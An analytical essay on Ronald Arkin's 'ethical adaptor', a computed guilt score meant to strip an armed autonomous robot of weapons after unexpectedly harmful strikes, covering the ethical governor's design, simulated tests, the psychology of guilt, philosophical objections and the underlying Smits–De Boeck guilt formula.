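# Computed guilt as a restraint on armed robots: weapon limits during a mission and reflection after it

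## The proposal and the background it needs

The ethical adaptor is a software component meant to make an armed robot use less force once its attacks have done more harm than it predicted. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed it between 2007 and 2009. After every attack, the robot estimates the casualties and damage and compares them with the forecast it made before firing. If the harm is well above the forecast, the adaptor adds to a running total that the designers call guilt. As the total passes set thresholds, the robot loses its weapons for the rest of the mission, starting with the most destructive. Past a final limit, it can still scout but may not use lethal force until people have reviewed what happened. In their 2012 overview, *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner state that guilt here is a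 variable that changes what the robot does, and that they do not mean to suggest the robot feels anything.

Arkin calls these robots autonomous in the engineer's sense, meaning that once people have given them a task, they can designate a target and attack it without further human intervention. He does not mean that they have free will or moral agency. In a 2017 paper for the United Nations, Arkin wrote that a person still sets the mission and that the robot may use lethal force only in support of it. He describes a soldier's position the same way.

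### A small grant from the Army

Arkin proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years. Communications of the ACM reported that he planned to survey opinion in the first year, design the system in the second, and build and test a prototype in the third. Arkin told the magazine that the project had been hard to sell. The grant was smaller than any he had previously received from the Defense Department, and he suspected that this reflected the department's limited enthusiasm for the subject. When he raised robot ethics at an Army strategy meeting, he was surprised that nobody ridiculed the idea. He did not know whether the military would ever use the result.

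The survey closed in October 2007. In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, his final report to the Army, Arkin (2009) reports that 56% of participants objected to an autonomous robot taking human life, 66% wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, and 59% thought that an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The figures are a poor guide to public opinion because the survey was online and its typical respondent was a well-educated American or western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology. Even so, most of this technology-friendly group objected to letting a robot kill on its own.

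The design came out in 2007 as a technical report, *Governing Lethal Behavior*. In *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, a post on his security blog, Schneier (2008) called the report fascinating and long (117 pages) and reproduced its conclusion, which describes the work as "very preliminary and subject to major revision". One of the report's four recommendations outlined what became the adaptor: using "affective functions", meaning computed stand-ins for emotion, to adapt the robot's behaviour after an unethical act. Arkin's book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, followed in spring 2009. That December, he and his student Patrick Ulam published *An Ethical Adaptor* (2009), which presents a working prototype with guilt as its only emotion. The 2012 overview describes that work again alongside the group's research on trust and deception in robots.

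By September 2009 Arkin could tell the Army that the project had met all its goals. It had promised a survey and a demonstration in simulation, not a robot ready for war.

### Why Arkin thinks robots could do better than soldiers

The adaptor is part of a larger argument built on Arkin's hypothesis that autonomous robots could one day obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do. These laws are the international treaties and conventions that limit how armies may fight, including the Geneva Conventions. Arkin does not expect robots to be perfect, but he argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that if they made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, fewer civilians would die and less property would be ruined.

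Arkin's first reason is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who cannot tell whether the figure in a doorway has a rifle may shoot because waiting could get him killed, but a robot can wait, and its commander can accept losing it. A robot also need not feel fear, anger or frustration in a fight. It can avoid what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, the habit under stress of bending new information to fit existing beliefs, which Arkin thinks contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He expects robots to have better sensors than people, such as radar that works through walls, and to combine reports from many sources faster. A robot serving in a mixed unit might also report its human comrades' violations, and its presence alone might deter some.

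Some of these reasons require much more capable robots than others. Almost any robot can operate without anger or a life to protect. But by Arkin's own account, the sensing and the fast combination of reports depended on technology that was not yet available, and a robot can report a violation only if it can recognise one.

The rest of Arkin's case concerns human soldiers and relies on a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office, which surveyed soldiers and marines who had served in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, by damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone when there was no need, and 17% thought all noncombatants should count as insurgents. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines thought noncombatants were owed dignity and respect, and 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not say they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an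 innocent person. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels.

The survey data are decent evidence that soldiers fall short ethically and that anger is a factor. But they cover only the human side of the hypothesis, which compares soldiers with robots that did not exist. Arkin himself writes that it is too early to tell whether the venture will succeed. His list of "daunting problems" includes how to adapt a robot's ethical constraints after it has violated them, which is the adaptor's task.

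Much of the argument depends on the assumption that machines will become able to tell combatants from civilians reliably and to estimate accurately how uncertain each judgement is. In 2012 Arkin and colleagues described this as "beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations", but they believed that faster computers, more kinds of sensor and data from networked forces would eventually enable machines to outperform humans. If this forecast is wrong, better rules inside the robot will not make the proposal work, because a rule that protects civilians cannot protect a civilian whom the robot has mistaken for a soldier.

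Arkin also proposed only limited uses for such robots. In an essay on the website of The World (2013), written shortly before the book appeared, he reserved them for "the so-called war after next" and for missions such as clearing buildings or countering snipers. He said they should not replace soldiers one for one. He intended them for total war, not for places with high concentrations of civilians, and acknowledged that this ruled out many of the conflicts the United States was then engaged in.

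### Four components and the law they apply

The architecture adds four ethical components to an ordinary robot control system. They act at different times.

Before the mission, the *responsibility advisor* shows the people who send the robot out what they are taking responsibility for. It also handles any override, a human decision to lift a restriction that the system has imposed. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype.

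*Ethical behavioural control* works while the robot is deciding what to do. It builds the constraints into the robot's behaviours, so that the robot should seldom propose an unlawful attack.

The *ethical governor* checks each proposed attack just before it would happen and blocks those that break the rules. Arkin named it after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits. The *ethical adaptor* acts last, after the weapon has fired.

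The governor applies the laws of war, which contain prohibitions, and the rules of engagement, which are a military's own instructions on when and against whom its forces may fire. The rules of engagement add further prohibitions and also obligations, such as a requirement to attack enemy convoys in a given area. In the project's notation, ρ is any response that the robot's controller proposes, and the governor must keep every ρ out of the set of unethical lethal responses. It lets an acceptable response through and replaces an unacceptable one with either an acceptable alternative or the null response ø, in which case the robot does not fire.

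The check runs in a fixed order. It starts only if the robot has authority to use lethal force, a military need exists and somebody has assumed responsibility. The governor then checks whether the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. If so, it goes through the prohibitions, and any one that applies stops the attack. If none applies, it looks for an obligation. Even if the target is lawful, the robot may fire only if the rules of engagement require the attack.

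The governor then applies proportionality, the principle that an act of war must not do damage out of proportion to its military purpose. It makes a *collateral damage estimate*, a prediction of the harm to civilians and civilian property, and searches the available weapons, targeting patterns and release positions for a combination likely to destroy the target with as little of that harm as possible. How much harm it allows depends on *military necessity*, which in this design means the importance of the target or the mission. The prototype graded necessity from 1 to 5, allowing no collateral damage at grade 1 and even high levels at grade 5. The designers made up these values for the demonstration.

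The search reflects what the philosopher Michael Walzer called double intention. The older doctrine of double effect excuses the deaths of innocents if the attacker did not intend them and they are not out of proportion to the military purpose. Walzer also required the attacker to try to minimize such deaths, and the governor does a mechanical version of this when it compares release positions.

### The funeral

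Arkin and colleagues tested the governor in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions, and modelled one scenario loosely on a real event. A simulated drone flies a set route with permission to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside designated kill zones. The area contains no known high-priority targets, so military necessity is low. The group set the drone's controller to attack every enemy it identified, which left all restraint to the governor. Ethical behavioural control therefore played no part in the test.

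Inside a kill zone the drone comes upon a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral. The controller proposes to attack. The governor assembles the relevant facts as logical statements, among them that the drone has identified the target and that the target is close to a cultural landmark (the designers had classed the cemetery as one). It then tests these facts against the prohibitions. One of them, which derives from the legal protection of cultural property, has this form:

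TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

Both conditions are met, so the prohibition applies. The governor suppresses the attack and sends the reason to the robot's planning system, which informs the human commander. The governor does not go on to assess proportionality, and the number of civilians among the mourners does not affect the decision.

This works as a test of logic, but it shows little about perception, because no real sensor had to pick out soldiers in a crowd of mourners. The restraint also depends on one entry in the robot's data. If the cemetery had been missing from the map, that prohibition would not have applied. If the rules of engagement then required an attack on such a group, and the collateral damage estimate also missed the civilians present, the drone would have fired with the governor's permission. The governor has no procedure for what happens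 after such an attack, and would evaluate the next target in the same way.

After the weapon lands, the robot makes a *battle damage assessment*, an estimate of the harm actually done, using information from its own sensors, commanders on the ground and any other intelligence it can get. If the harm exceeds the earlier prediction by enough, the adaptor raises the robot's guilt score. In a demonstration of the adaptor, a simulated rotorcraft bombs an enemy unit after predicting no civilian harm. The attack kills two noncombatants and heavily damages a civilian building, so the robot's guilt score rises. The governor had allowed the attack because of a bad estimate. The adaptor cannot undo the attack, but it can restrict the robot to less destructive weapons for the next engagement.

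Computed guilt depends on the same assumption about perception as the governor does. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that self-monitoring will work only if the robot's senses become good enough. In the rotorcraft demonstration, nearby troops discovered the two deaths. A robot with nobody on the ground to correct it might record no such deaths and keep all its weapons.

By design, the comparison also ignores harm that was predicted before the strike. In another of the group's simulated missions, an enemy convoy stands between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor finds a release position that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi, which it allows because the target is important enough. If they die, the battle damage assessment shows no more harm than estimated, and the guilt score does not change unless a human complains.

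## Guilt in people and guilt in a machine

Arkin and colleagues took the word guilt and its definition from psychology, relying mainly on Jonathan Haidt. In *The Moral Emotions* (2003), Haidt calls an emotion moral if it concerns the welfare of society or of people other than the one who feels it. He sorts these emotions into four families. Contempt, anger and disgust are ways of condemning other people. Compassion is a response to other people's suffering, while gratitude and elevation (the uplift of seeing somebody behave well) are responses to their goodness. Shame, embarrassment and guilt are the self-conscious emotions, in which people judge themselves.

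An armed robot that has killed the wrong person needs to correct its own conduct, so Arkin and colleagues looked to the self-conscious emotions and chose guilt. They adopt Haidt's view that guilt is "caused by the violation of moral rules and imperatives", especially when somebody else has suffered. They left out compassion because they found too few models of it to program. They argue that a robot which strictly obeys the laws of war shows compassion anyway, since those laws protect civilians and the wounded. This stretches the meaning of compassion, because a robot can follow the Geneva Conventions without having any, even if the people who drafted them acted from it.

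Haidt's classification is open to question. *Moral Emotions* (2025), a handbook chapter, points out that several emotions accompany moral judgements or behaviour, and that researchers need to show more than this before calling an emotion characteristically moral. The adaptor does not depend on his classification, because its designers needed a process that improves conduct after harm, and guilt could serve as their model even if it had other uses too.

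### Bad act or bad person

Arkin and colleagues distinguish guilt, which condemns an act, from shame, which condemns the person who did it. The psychologists June Tangney and Ronda Dearing drew the same contrast. *Intersubjectivity and interaction as crucial for understanding the moral role of shame*, a critique of Tangney's research, sets out their reasoning that people find it easier to change what they do than what they are, so guilt tends to lead to apologies and attempts to repair the harm, whereas shame leads people to avoid others or lash out at them. *Integrating Guilt and Shame into the Self-Concept* describes a finding by Conway and Peetz that fits this account. People who recalled a past wrong as a specific act went on to make amends, but people who recalled it in abstract terms tended to behave in ways consistent with the wrong.

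The contrast may understate the value of shame. Tangney and a colleague claimed, based on a study of prisoners, that only psychopaths lack the capacity for shame. The critique takes this as a hint that shame is connected to moral sensibility in everyone.

Guilt suits a robot because it concerns a particular act, which somebody can then correct. The adaptor's guilt score is only partly tied to particular acts. Each increase comes from one attack or complaint, but the score is a running total, and once it passes the guilt limit the robot may not use lethal force against anyone. A commander who put the same restriction on a soldier would be showing that he no longer trusted the soldier with a weapon. That is a judgement about the soldier rather than about one act, so a robot at its guilt limit is in a position closer to shame than to guilt.

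### What guilt leads people to do

Psychologists used to disagree about whether guilt punishes people so that they don't repeat a wrong or pushes them to make amends. In *A Dynamic Model of Guilt* (2007), David Amodio, Patricia Devine and Eddie Harmon-Jones proposed that it does both, one after the other. In their model, guilty people first draw back, then become eager to act when they see a chance to repair the damage.

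To test this, they showed White volunteers White, Black and Asian faces while recording their brain activity with EEG (electrodes on the scalp). They then gave the volunteers false scores for how positively they had reacted. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *My Bad! Why We Feel Guilt in the First Place*, volunteers who were told they had reacted negatively to Black faces reported more guilt, anxiety and sadness, and guilt rose the most. Activity at the front of the brain also shifted away from the left side, a change that researchers associate with less willingness to approach things.

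Next, the volunteers read magazine headlines. Most were filler, but three were about reducing prejudice, such as "10 ways to reduce prejudice in everyday life". Volunteers who had felt guiltier were more interested in these three, and their interest was associated with a shift in brain activity back towards the left.

This is decent evidence for a change in motivation, but it does not show anyone making amends. The volunteers had not wronged anybody in the laboratory, and showing interest in a headline required no sacrifice. Their guilt also came from invented scores, so it depended on what they believed they had done. The robot's guilt score can go wrong in a similar way, because an operator's complaint raises it whether or not the complaint is justified.

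*A Theory of Guilt Appeals* cites an early experiment by Regan, Williams and Sparling in which a man asked passers-by to take his photograph and let some of them believe they had broken his camera. Shortly afterwards, a woman walked past with a torn shopping bag. Of those who thought they had broken the camera, 55% helped her, compared with 15% of the others. The woman had nothing to do with the camera, so guilt towards one person seems to have made people more helpful to another.

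*Negative Self-Disclosure on the Web* summarises studies which suggest that not every unpleasant feeling has the same effect as guilt. In games where each player could gain at the others' expense, people were more generous after recalling something they felt guilty about, or after making an unfair offer in an earlier round. They did not become more generous when experimenters induced fear instead.

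Similar behaviour appears early in life. *The expression of self-conscious emotions and their motivational and communicative function* describes a study in which toddlers broke what they believed was an experimenter's favourite toy. Those who confessed or tried to mend it went on to help her more often and more quickly with something else. A second study found the same association in children aged two to five. Nobody assigned the children to feel guilty, so the helpful ones may have been kinder or bolder to begin with. The same problem affects *Empathy, Guilt Proneness, and Gender*, which found more helping behaviour among people more prone to guilt.

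Guilt can also do harm. *The Role of Guilt and Empathy on Prosocial Behavior* (Scaffidi Abbate, Misuraca and colleagues, 2022) starts from earlier findings that a guilty person may compensate a victim at the expense of someone else who is present. According to *Shame and Guilt-Proneness in Adolescents*, guilt becomes unhealthy when it merges with shame, when people feel responsible for events they could not control, or when they have no way to make amends.

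These studies leave a large gap in the support for an armed robot's guilt score. They mostly measure helping, and none of the experiments measured whether a guilty person uses less force the next time. *Shame and Guilt-Proneness in Adolescents* reports that guilt correlates with less aggression in young people, but that doesn't establish that guilt is the cause.

The studies also leave open whether the feeling of guilt itself changes conduct. A person who feels guilty usually also believes that he did something wrong, and that belief could be the cause instead. *Negative Self-Disclosure on the Web* cites one experiment that induced guilt without the participants' awareness and still increased helping. This suggests that people need not know why they are being helpful, although the participants may still have felt bad.

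### Regret, remorse and the unlucky driver

People can regret anything they wish had gone otherwise, including bad weather and other people's mistakes. Remorse is narrower and more painful. It concerns a wrong that the person admits doing, and it usually involves thinking about whoever it hurt. Guilt also involves the thought of having done wrong, but a person can feel guilty about breaking a rule, such as a promise to himself, even when there is no victim. Arkin's *Moral Emotions for Robots* treats remorse as separate from guilt and lists it among the emotions he hoped to add to robots that care for children or the elderly.

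In his 1976 essay on moral luck, the philosopher Bernard Williams described another emotion, which he called agent-regret. His example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Everyone who hears of it regrets the death, but the driver feels something that a bystander cannot, because he killed the child. Friends will rightly tell him that it was not his fault, but Williams thought we would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too easily and felt no more than a bystander would. The driver may also want to do something for the family, even though he is not to blame.

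Thomas Nagel, replying to Williams, raised a related puzzle about drivers who *are* at fault. Two people drive home equally drunk and swerve onto the pavement, where one hits a pedestrian and the other hits no one. We blame the first far more, although they differ only in luck. This conflicts with the common belief that people deserve blame only for what they could control.

The adaptor raises the same puzzle. Suppose two drones attack identical targets with identical bombs. Both have the same information and predict no harm to civilians. After one drone releases its bomb, a man comes round a corner and dies in the blast. That drone's guilt score rises, and it may lose its bombs for the rest of the mission. The other drone keeps all its weapons, although it made the same decision.

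A human pilot who carried out the unlucky drone's attack ought to feel agent-regret, because he killed the civilian, even though he meant no harm and made no mistake. The designers' rule for when the score should rise is close to this, since it restricts guilt to the unintended effects of the robot's actions. The rule fits less well with the definition they took from Haidt. Nobody broke a moral rule in the unlucky attack, and people most obviously feel guilty about things they did on purpose, such as betraying a friend. The restriction does make sense given that the ethical governor is supposed to block any attack the robot can recognise as forbidden, which should leave only mistakes and accidents for the adaptor.

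The adaptor's response, however, resembles a response to fault, because it takes weapons away from the drone, whereas Williams's driver can keep his licence. The best defence of this is that nobody can tell straight away whether a death came from bad luck or a bad forecast. Suppose a robot correctly estimates that one in fifty attacks of a certain kind will kill a passer-by. Over many attacks some civilians will die even though its estimate is right. But if the collateral damage estimate is a single figure, such as no deaths, comparing it with the actual deaths cannot distinguish this robot from one that estimates badly. Taking away the robot's bombs is therefore a reasonable precaution until somebody has investigated. Police forces take a similar precaution, without calling it guilt, when they remove an officer from patrol after a shooting before they know whether it was justified.

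The rule is only a partial precaution, though. If a robot makes a terrible estimate but, like the lucky drunk driver, happens to hit nobody, its guilt score does not change, and it goes on to the next attack with the same faulty estimator and all its weapons. To catch that robot, the adaptor would also have to count near misses.

### What the adaptor copies and what it leaves out

The designers reproduced some parts of human guilt and dropped others:

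| Part of guilt | In people | In the adaptor |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The belief that one has done wrong, especially if somebody suffered | Harm well above the forecast, or human criticism |
| Amount | Stronger for some wrongs, and in some people, than others | A score that increases with casualties and damage |
| Changed conduct | Withdrawal, then efforts to put things right | Loss of weapons, starting with the most destructive |
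| Feeling | Distress | None |
| Understanding | A grasp of what was wrong and what it meant to the victim | A count of casualties and damage |
| Repair | Confession, apology, help for the victim | None |

The calculation of the amount of guilt is also based on a psychological model, by Smits and De Boeck, of how likely a person is to feel guilty in a given situation.

Repair is the most surprising omission, because the designers knew about it. Arkin and colleagues cite work by Amodio's group and describe how guilt makes people less willing to deal with the person they wronged until they have a chance to make amends. Their adaptor includes only the withdrawal. A guilty robot could have called for medics or marked the site for rescuers without feeling anything, but this one leaves the people it has hurt without help. Without some form of repair, its guilt score can only rise during a mission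 unless a human operator overrides it. In people, guilt with no outlet is one of the unhealthy kinds, though the robot does not suffer from it.

### The argument that function is enough

Arkin and colleagues accept that their robot feels no guilt. They claim only that the guilt variable can modify what the robot does, not that anything makes up for the missing feeling.

The philosopher Zac Cogley goes further in The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*. He has in mind future military robots that choose their own targets and learn from experience, and he argues that they will need a state he calls "machine guilt". His case has six steps:

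1. Robots that work among people will sometimes make moral mistakes, however well engineers design them.
2. They therefore need a mechanism that makes them revise how they represent a situation after getting it wrong.
3. In people, guilt is at least partly such a mechanism. Other people's criticism sets it off, and the guilty person comes to see the situation differently.
4. To do this job, a robot must be able to represent that an act was wrong and how serious the wrong was, and these representations must change how it values the acts open to it in future.
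5. None of this requires pain or any other unpleasant feeling.
6. So a robot can have a state that does the corrective work of guilt without feeling guilty.

Cogley supports the claim about pain by noting that a robot could monitor the condition of its parts without anything hurting. Even in people, the sensory side of pain can be separated from its unpleasantness. He does not insist that the resulting state is real guilt, and says he is not interested in whether the word fits.

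Cogley's description of what guilt does is a weaker point. He says that guilt corrects errors "at least in part", but he leaves out that it also makes people want to help others, sometimes including those they have harmed, as the experiments suggest. If guilt's function is what matters, a machine that only corrects errors has only part of that function, whatever it feels.

Cogley cites the work of Arkin and colleagues as a rudimentary example of software that uses emotions such as guilt to make ethical decisions. But during a mission the adaptor does not meet his standard. It registers that harm exceeded the forecast and has a number for how serious this was, but it does not revise how the robot represents targets or values its options. A robot that has mistaken a school for a barracks will keep making that mistake, though it will use a smaller weapon. The designers left that kind of learning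 to after-action reflection, a planned process that would run after the mission.

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, gives a more general argument that machines could be moral agents without feeling. On Semler's account, a moral agent must be able to act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality, and none of these requires conscious experience. People believe that Switzerland is a country without this belief feeling like anything, and drivers brake without noticing each press of the pedal. Semler thinks moral agency could work the same way.

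Semler's argument suggests that future machines might be capable of guilt, because it does not treat a lack of feeling as an obstacle, but they would need moral concepts. Toddlers can act, but Semler does not count them as moral agents because they lack these concepts. Having a concept means being able to use it flexibly. Somebody who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute. The adaptor can add a dead civilian to a sum but cannot use the information in any other way, so it falls far short of the understanding Semler requires.

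### Reasons and respect

Three other philosophers, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, deny that a robot could ever act for the right reasons. Semler counts them among those who think that moral judgement requires conscious experience. In their view, a robot may reliably attack only lawful targets and still act for no moral reason. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier who behaves correctly but is unmoved by the moral reasons for doing so. Most people would be uneasy about sending an army of such soldiers to war.

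Cogley replies that this rests on an outdated picture of computing, in which a robot can only follow rules written in advance. Machine-learning systems such as AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, learn for themselves which features of a position matter, which Cogley sees as a way of becoming sensitive to reasons. His reply doesn't apply to the adaptor, which consists of rules and numbers that somebody wrote in advance.

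Even so, the sociopath comparison does not show that the adaptor fails to restrain the robot. When the guilt score passes the threshold for bombs, the robot cannot drop one, whatever the reason. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also accept that other considerations could outweigh their objection, for example if robots made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. If the adaptor prevented deaths, that would count in the robots' favour.

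The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to building ethics into robots. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he calls ethics "a realm of meanings". He argues that judging whether a killing is murder requires applying ideas such as intention, legitimacy and justice, and that understanding why murder is terrible takes more than rules for telling it apart from other killings, because its meaning depends on a network of moral and emotional responses. He concludes that a machine without full moral agency could count as ethical only if ethics were nothing but behaviour, a view he rejects.

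If Sparrow is right, the adaptor's variable is not guilt. It goes up by the same amount for any dead civilian and has no connection with grief, apology or the thought of a family waiting at home. But Arkin and colleagues never claimed such a connection, so they can agree with Sparrow on this point.

Sparrow also argues that sending a robot to kill people is disrespectful to them, even if they are enemy soldiers. Following Nagel, he holds that soldiers must relate to their enemies as persons even while trying to kill them. When a robot picks the target, nobody seems to relate to the victim in this way. Sparrow concedes that this version of his argument may fail if the robot is only a tool, because the officer who sent it could then relate to the victim as a person, much as an officer can when he launches a cruise missile at people he will never see.

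Sparrow therefore turns to what using such robots expresses. Mutilating a dead soldier causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt. He interprets public hostility to killer robots as a shared belief that killing people by robot treats them like vermin. He admits that his case rests partly on convention, which makes it weaker than many critics of these weapons would like. A guilt score would not meet his objection, because taking away the robot's missiles afterwards would show its victims no more respect, and people who object to being killed by a machine are unlikely to object less because it has a guilt score. But this is an objection to using the robot to kill, and it would stand even if the adaptor prevented every avoidable civilian death.

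### Should an ethical robot have emotions at all?

Arkin thinks moral emotions have a place in robots. In *Moral Emotions for Robots* he quotes Allen, Wallach and Smit, who contrast the Stoic view that emotions endanger ethical judgement with newer work suggesting that rational behaviour depends on emotions.

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson take a position close to the Stoic one. In their contribution to the joint paper *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), they write that people's feelings often lead them to behave unethically. They would rather have a robot follow an ethical principle, so they think ethical robots should not have emotions, though they should be able to recognise the feelings of the people they deal with. The Andersons also think it wrong to deliberately fool vulnerable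 people into believing that a robot has feelings for them.

This concern applies less to the adaptor than its vocabulary suggests, because the adaptor has no feelings that could override its rules and applies them the same way every time. The Andersons could accept the mechanism and ask Arkin to rename it. Their requirement that a robot recognise human feelings is harder to meet, since the adaptor counts only casualties, damaged buildings and criticism from friendly personnel, not anyone's grief or terror. The word guilt may also affect whom people blame when a robot kills, so the name matters even if it doesn't change how the machine behaves.

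### Robots that can be punished

Cogley developed machine guilt to answer a 2007 argument by Sparrow. Sparrow argued that if an autonomous robot commits a war crime, it may be unfair to punish the programmers or the commander, and pointless to punish the robot because it cannot suffer, which would leave nobody to punish for the crime.

Cogley thinks it could make sense to punish the robot. Among other uses, blame marks an act as wrong and is meant to get the wrongdoer to acknowledge it. A robot with machine guilt could respond to both by accepting the criticism and reporting that it was changing its representations. It would therefore deserve blame for what it did within its field of operation. Punishment could then add to what the robot learned, deter other agents and show the victims' side that somebody took their deaths seriously.

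He concedes that punishment in the strict sense has to harm the person punished, and a robot without feelings cannot be harmed in that way. So he proposes "punishment*", which means disabling or destroying a robot in a way that expresses condemnation. He argues that wanting the offender to feel pain is a poor reason for punishing people, too. If pain matters only because it teaches human offenders, a robot that can learn without it is better off.

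The adaptor disables a robot's weapons after a wrongful killing, but this does not express condemnation or teach the robot anything. Cogley thinks it would be wrong to send a robot into situations that demand moral discrimination if it could not update its representations after an error. A robot with only the run-time part of the adaptor would not meet this requirement.

It is also unclear what punishment would add for a robot that could pass this test. Cogley asks why engineers should not build a robot that revises its representations as soon as someone tells it that it did wrong. He answers that they could, and that the choice depends on how closely people want to copy the way they treat each other. Telling such a robot that it did wrong would be enough to change its future conduct, so any remaining reason to punish it concerns the people watching.

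### Objections that affect restraint

Kevin LaGrandeur (2015), in *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, notes that artificial guilt starts working only after the robot has committed an atrocity. Arkin hoped that the robot would then learn to avoid similar situations. But few situations in battle are alike, and LaGrandeur asks how many atrocities one robot would have to commit before it had enough examples to learn from.

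The question about learning is serious for after-action reflection, in which the robot is supposed to learn from its mistakes, but less so for the weapon lock. The lock's crudeness helps here, because a robot that has lost the use of its bombs cannot drop one on the next target, whether or not that target resembles the last.

The lateness is harder to excuse. LaGrandeur says that this is just how guilt works, but people can also expect to feel guilty and hold back for that reason, a tendency known as guilt aversion. A soldier may decide not to shoot because he can imagine living with the result. The adaptor does not look ahead, so all the restraint before the attack has to come from the governor and its rules. The guilt score adds restraint only after the harm.

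LaGrandeur's other objections apply less well to this design. He objects to treating guilt as either true or false, because human guilt comes in degrees. The adaptor that Arkin and colleagues describe also works in degrees, raising its guilt score with the harm and removing weapons in stages. LaGrandeur also worries that building a machine that truly felt guilt might mean creating a being that suffers. The adaptor's guilt is only a stored number, but this concern would matter a great deal for some future machine.

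Sparrow's argument about human oversight is a stronger objection to the device than his remarks about meaning. Arkin had suggested that a human could monitor the robot's ethical reasoning and step in when it was about to go wrong. Others proposed that the robot should ask for help in difficult cases. Sparrow answers that recognising a difficult case takes the same judgement as resolving it, so a robot whose ethical judgements we cannot trust will not reliably ask for help when it should.

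The same goes for the adaptor's self-assessment. A robot that mistook a group of farmers for fighters before it fired may well make the same mistake afterwards. It will then count the dead as enemies, and its battle damage assessment will match its forecast. The ability to feel remorse would not solve this, because a soldier who believed the farmers were fighters would see no reason to feel it.

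## How the guilt score is calculated

The formula for the robot's guilt comes from research on teenagers. Smits (2003), in *Item response models for self-report data on emotional responses*, a doctoral thesis at the Catholic University of Leuven in Belgium, describes a model of guilt that he developed with his supervisor, Paul De Boeck. They adapted it from a family of models that psychologists often use for ability tests. In a test, a student's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. In the guilt model, a person's chance of feeling guilty depends on how easily that person feels guilt and how strongly the situation provokes it:

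logit(P_ij) = a_j(β_j − θ_i)

P_ij is the probability that person i feels guilty in situation j. Its logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), which is 0 when P is 0.5, positive when P is higher and negative when P is lower. β_j is the situation's power to make people feel guilty. θ_i is the person's guilt threshold, so somebody with a low θ feels guilty easily. The weight a_j determines how much the gap between β and θ matters. When a_j is large, the situation separates guilt-prone people sharply from everybody else, and when it is near zero, everybody has a roughly 50% chance of feeling guilty.

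The model then breaks β_j down into components:

β_j = σ_1β_j1 + σ_2β_j2 + … + σ_Kβ_jK + τ

Each β_jk measures how strongly the situation provokes one component of guilt, such as worrying about what one did. The weight σ_k is the importance of that component, and τ is a scaling constant.

Smits and De Boeck asked 46 students to describe occasions when they had felt guilty, then chose ten, including telling a friend's secret and leaving a brass band after learning the trumpet there for free. They drew five components of guilt from the psychological literature. These were responsibility, breaking a norm, judging one's own act to be bad, worrying about it and wanting to make up for it. Twelve judges rated the situations on the first three. The judges agreed so closely about responsibility that the researchers treated it as a fact about the situation and left it out. The ratings for broken norms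 and bad acts were almost perfectly correlated (0.98), so the researchers kept only broken norms.

In the main study, 268 students aged 17 to 19 imagined themselves in each situation. They answered one question about each of the three remaining components and one about whether they would feel guilty. Worry had the largest weight (0.591), followed by wanting to make amends (0.300) and breaking a norm (0.245).

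Telling the secret scored 1.006 for worry, 0.830 for amends and 1.272 for breaking a norm. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results to the constant, −0.082, gives a β of 1.073. The value of a for this situation was 2, so a student with a threshold of 0 has a logit of 2 × 1.073 = 2.146, which is a 90% chance of feeling guilty. A less guilt-prone student with a threshold of 1 has a 54% chance. Leaving the brass band had a β of −2.242 and an a of 1, so the same two students have chances of 10% and 4%.

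The weighted sum fitted the students' answers well. Its values for the ten situations correlated at 0.99 with values that Smits and De Boeck estimated without assuming a weighted sum. But they decline to make strong claims from ten situations and one age group. The students also reported only how guilty they would feel in hypothetical situations.

In the situation with the worst injury of the ten, the students imagined watching others tamper with a rope slide and giving no warning, after which a member of a youth group fell from it and passed out. This situation had a β of 0.412, well below the β for telling a secret. Physical harm was evidently not what mainly determined how guilty these students expected to feel, but it is nearly all that the robot's version counts.

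### From a probability to an amount

Arkin writes that the ethical adaptor incorporates this model. It uses the same algebra, but the left-hand side has a new meaning:

Guilt_ij = a_j(β_j − θ_i)

Guilt_ij is now the amount of guilt robot i should add to its score after situation j. Arkin and colleagues replaced the students' worries and wishes with casualties and damaged buildings. They also replaced the weights, which the psychologists had estimated from data, with arbitrary numbers for a proof of concept. They call these numbers placeholders and do not recommend them for any real mission. That warning applies to every calculation of the robot's guilt below.

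A person's guilt threshold in the model, θ, is the point at which a *single* situation has an even chance of making him feel guilty, while the robot's guilt limit caps a total that builds up over a whole mission. The two have little in common, although Arkin and colleagues liked the model particularly because they saw a resemblance between its threshold and the limit they had planned for the robot.

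Changing the score from a probability to an amount also makes it harder to interpret. Log-odds mean the same thing in any study, since 0 is always an even chance and each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The robot's guilt has no natural unit. In the published example, one attack produces a guilt of 57.75, which as log-odds would mean odds of roughly 10^25 to 1 that the robot felt guilty. As an amount, 57.75 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the robot's thresholds, which the designers also chose. If they doubled every threshold and every weight, along with θ and τ, the score would double and the robot would behave exactly as before.

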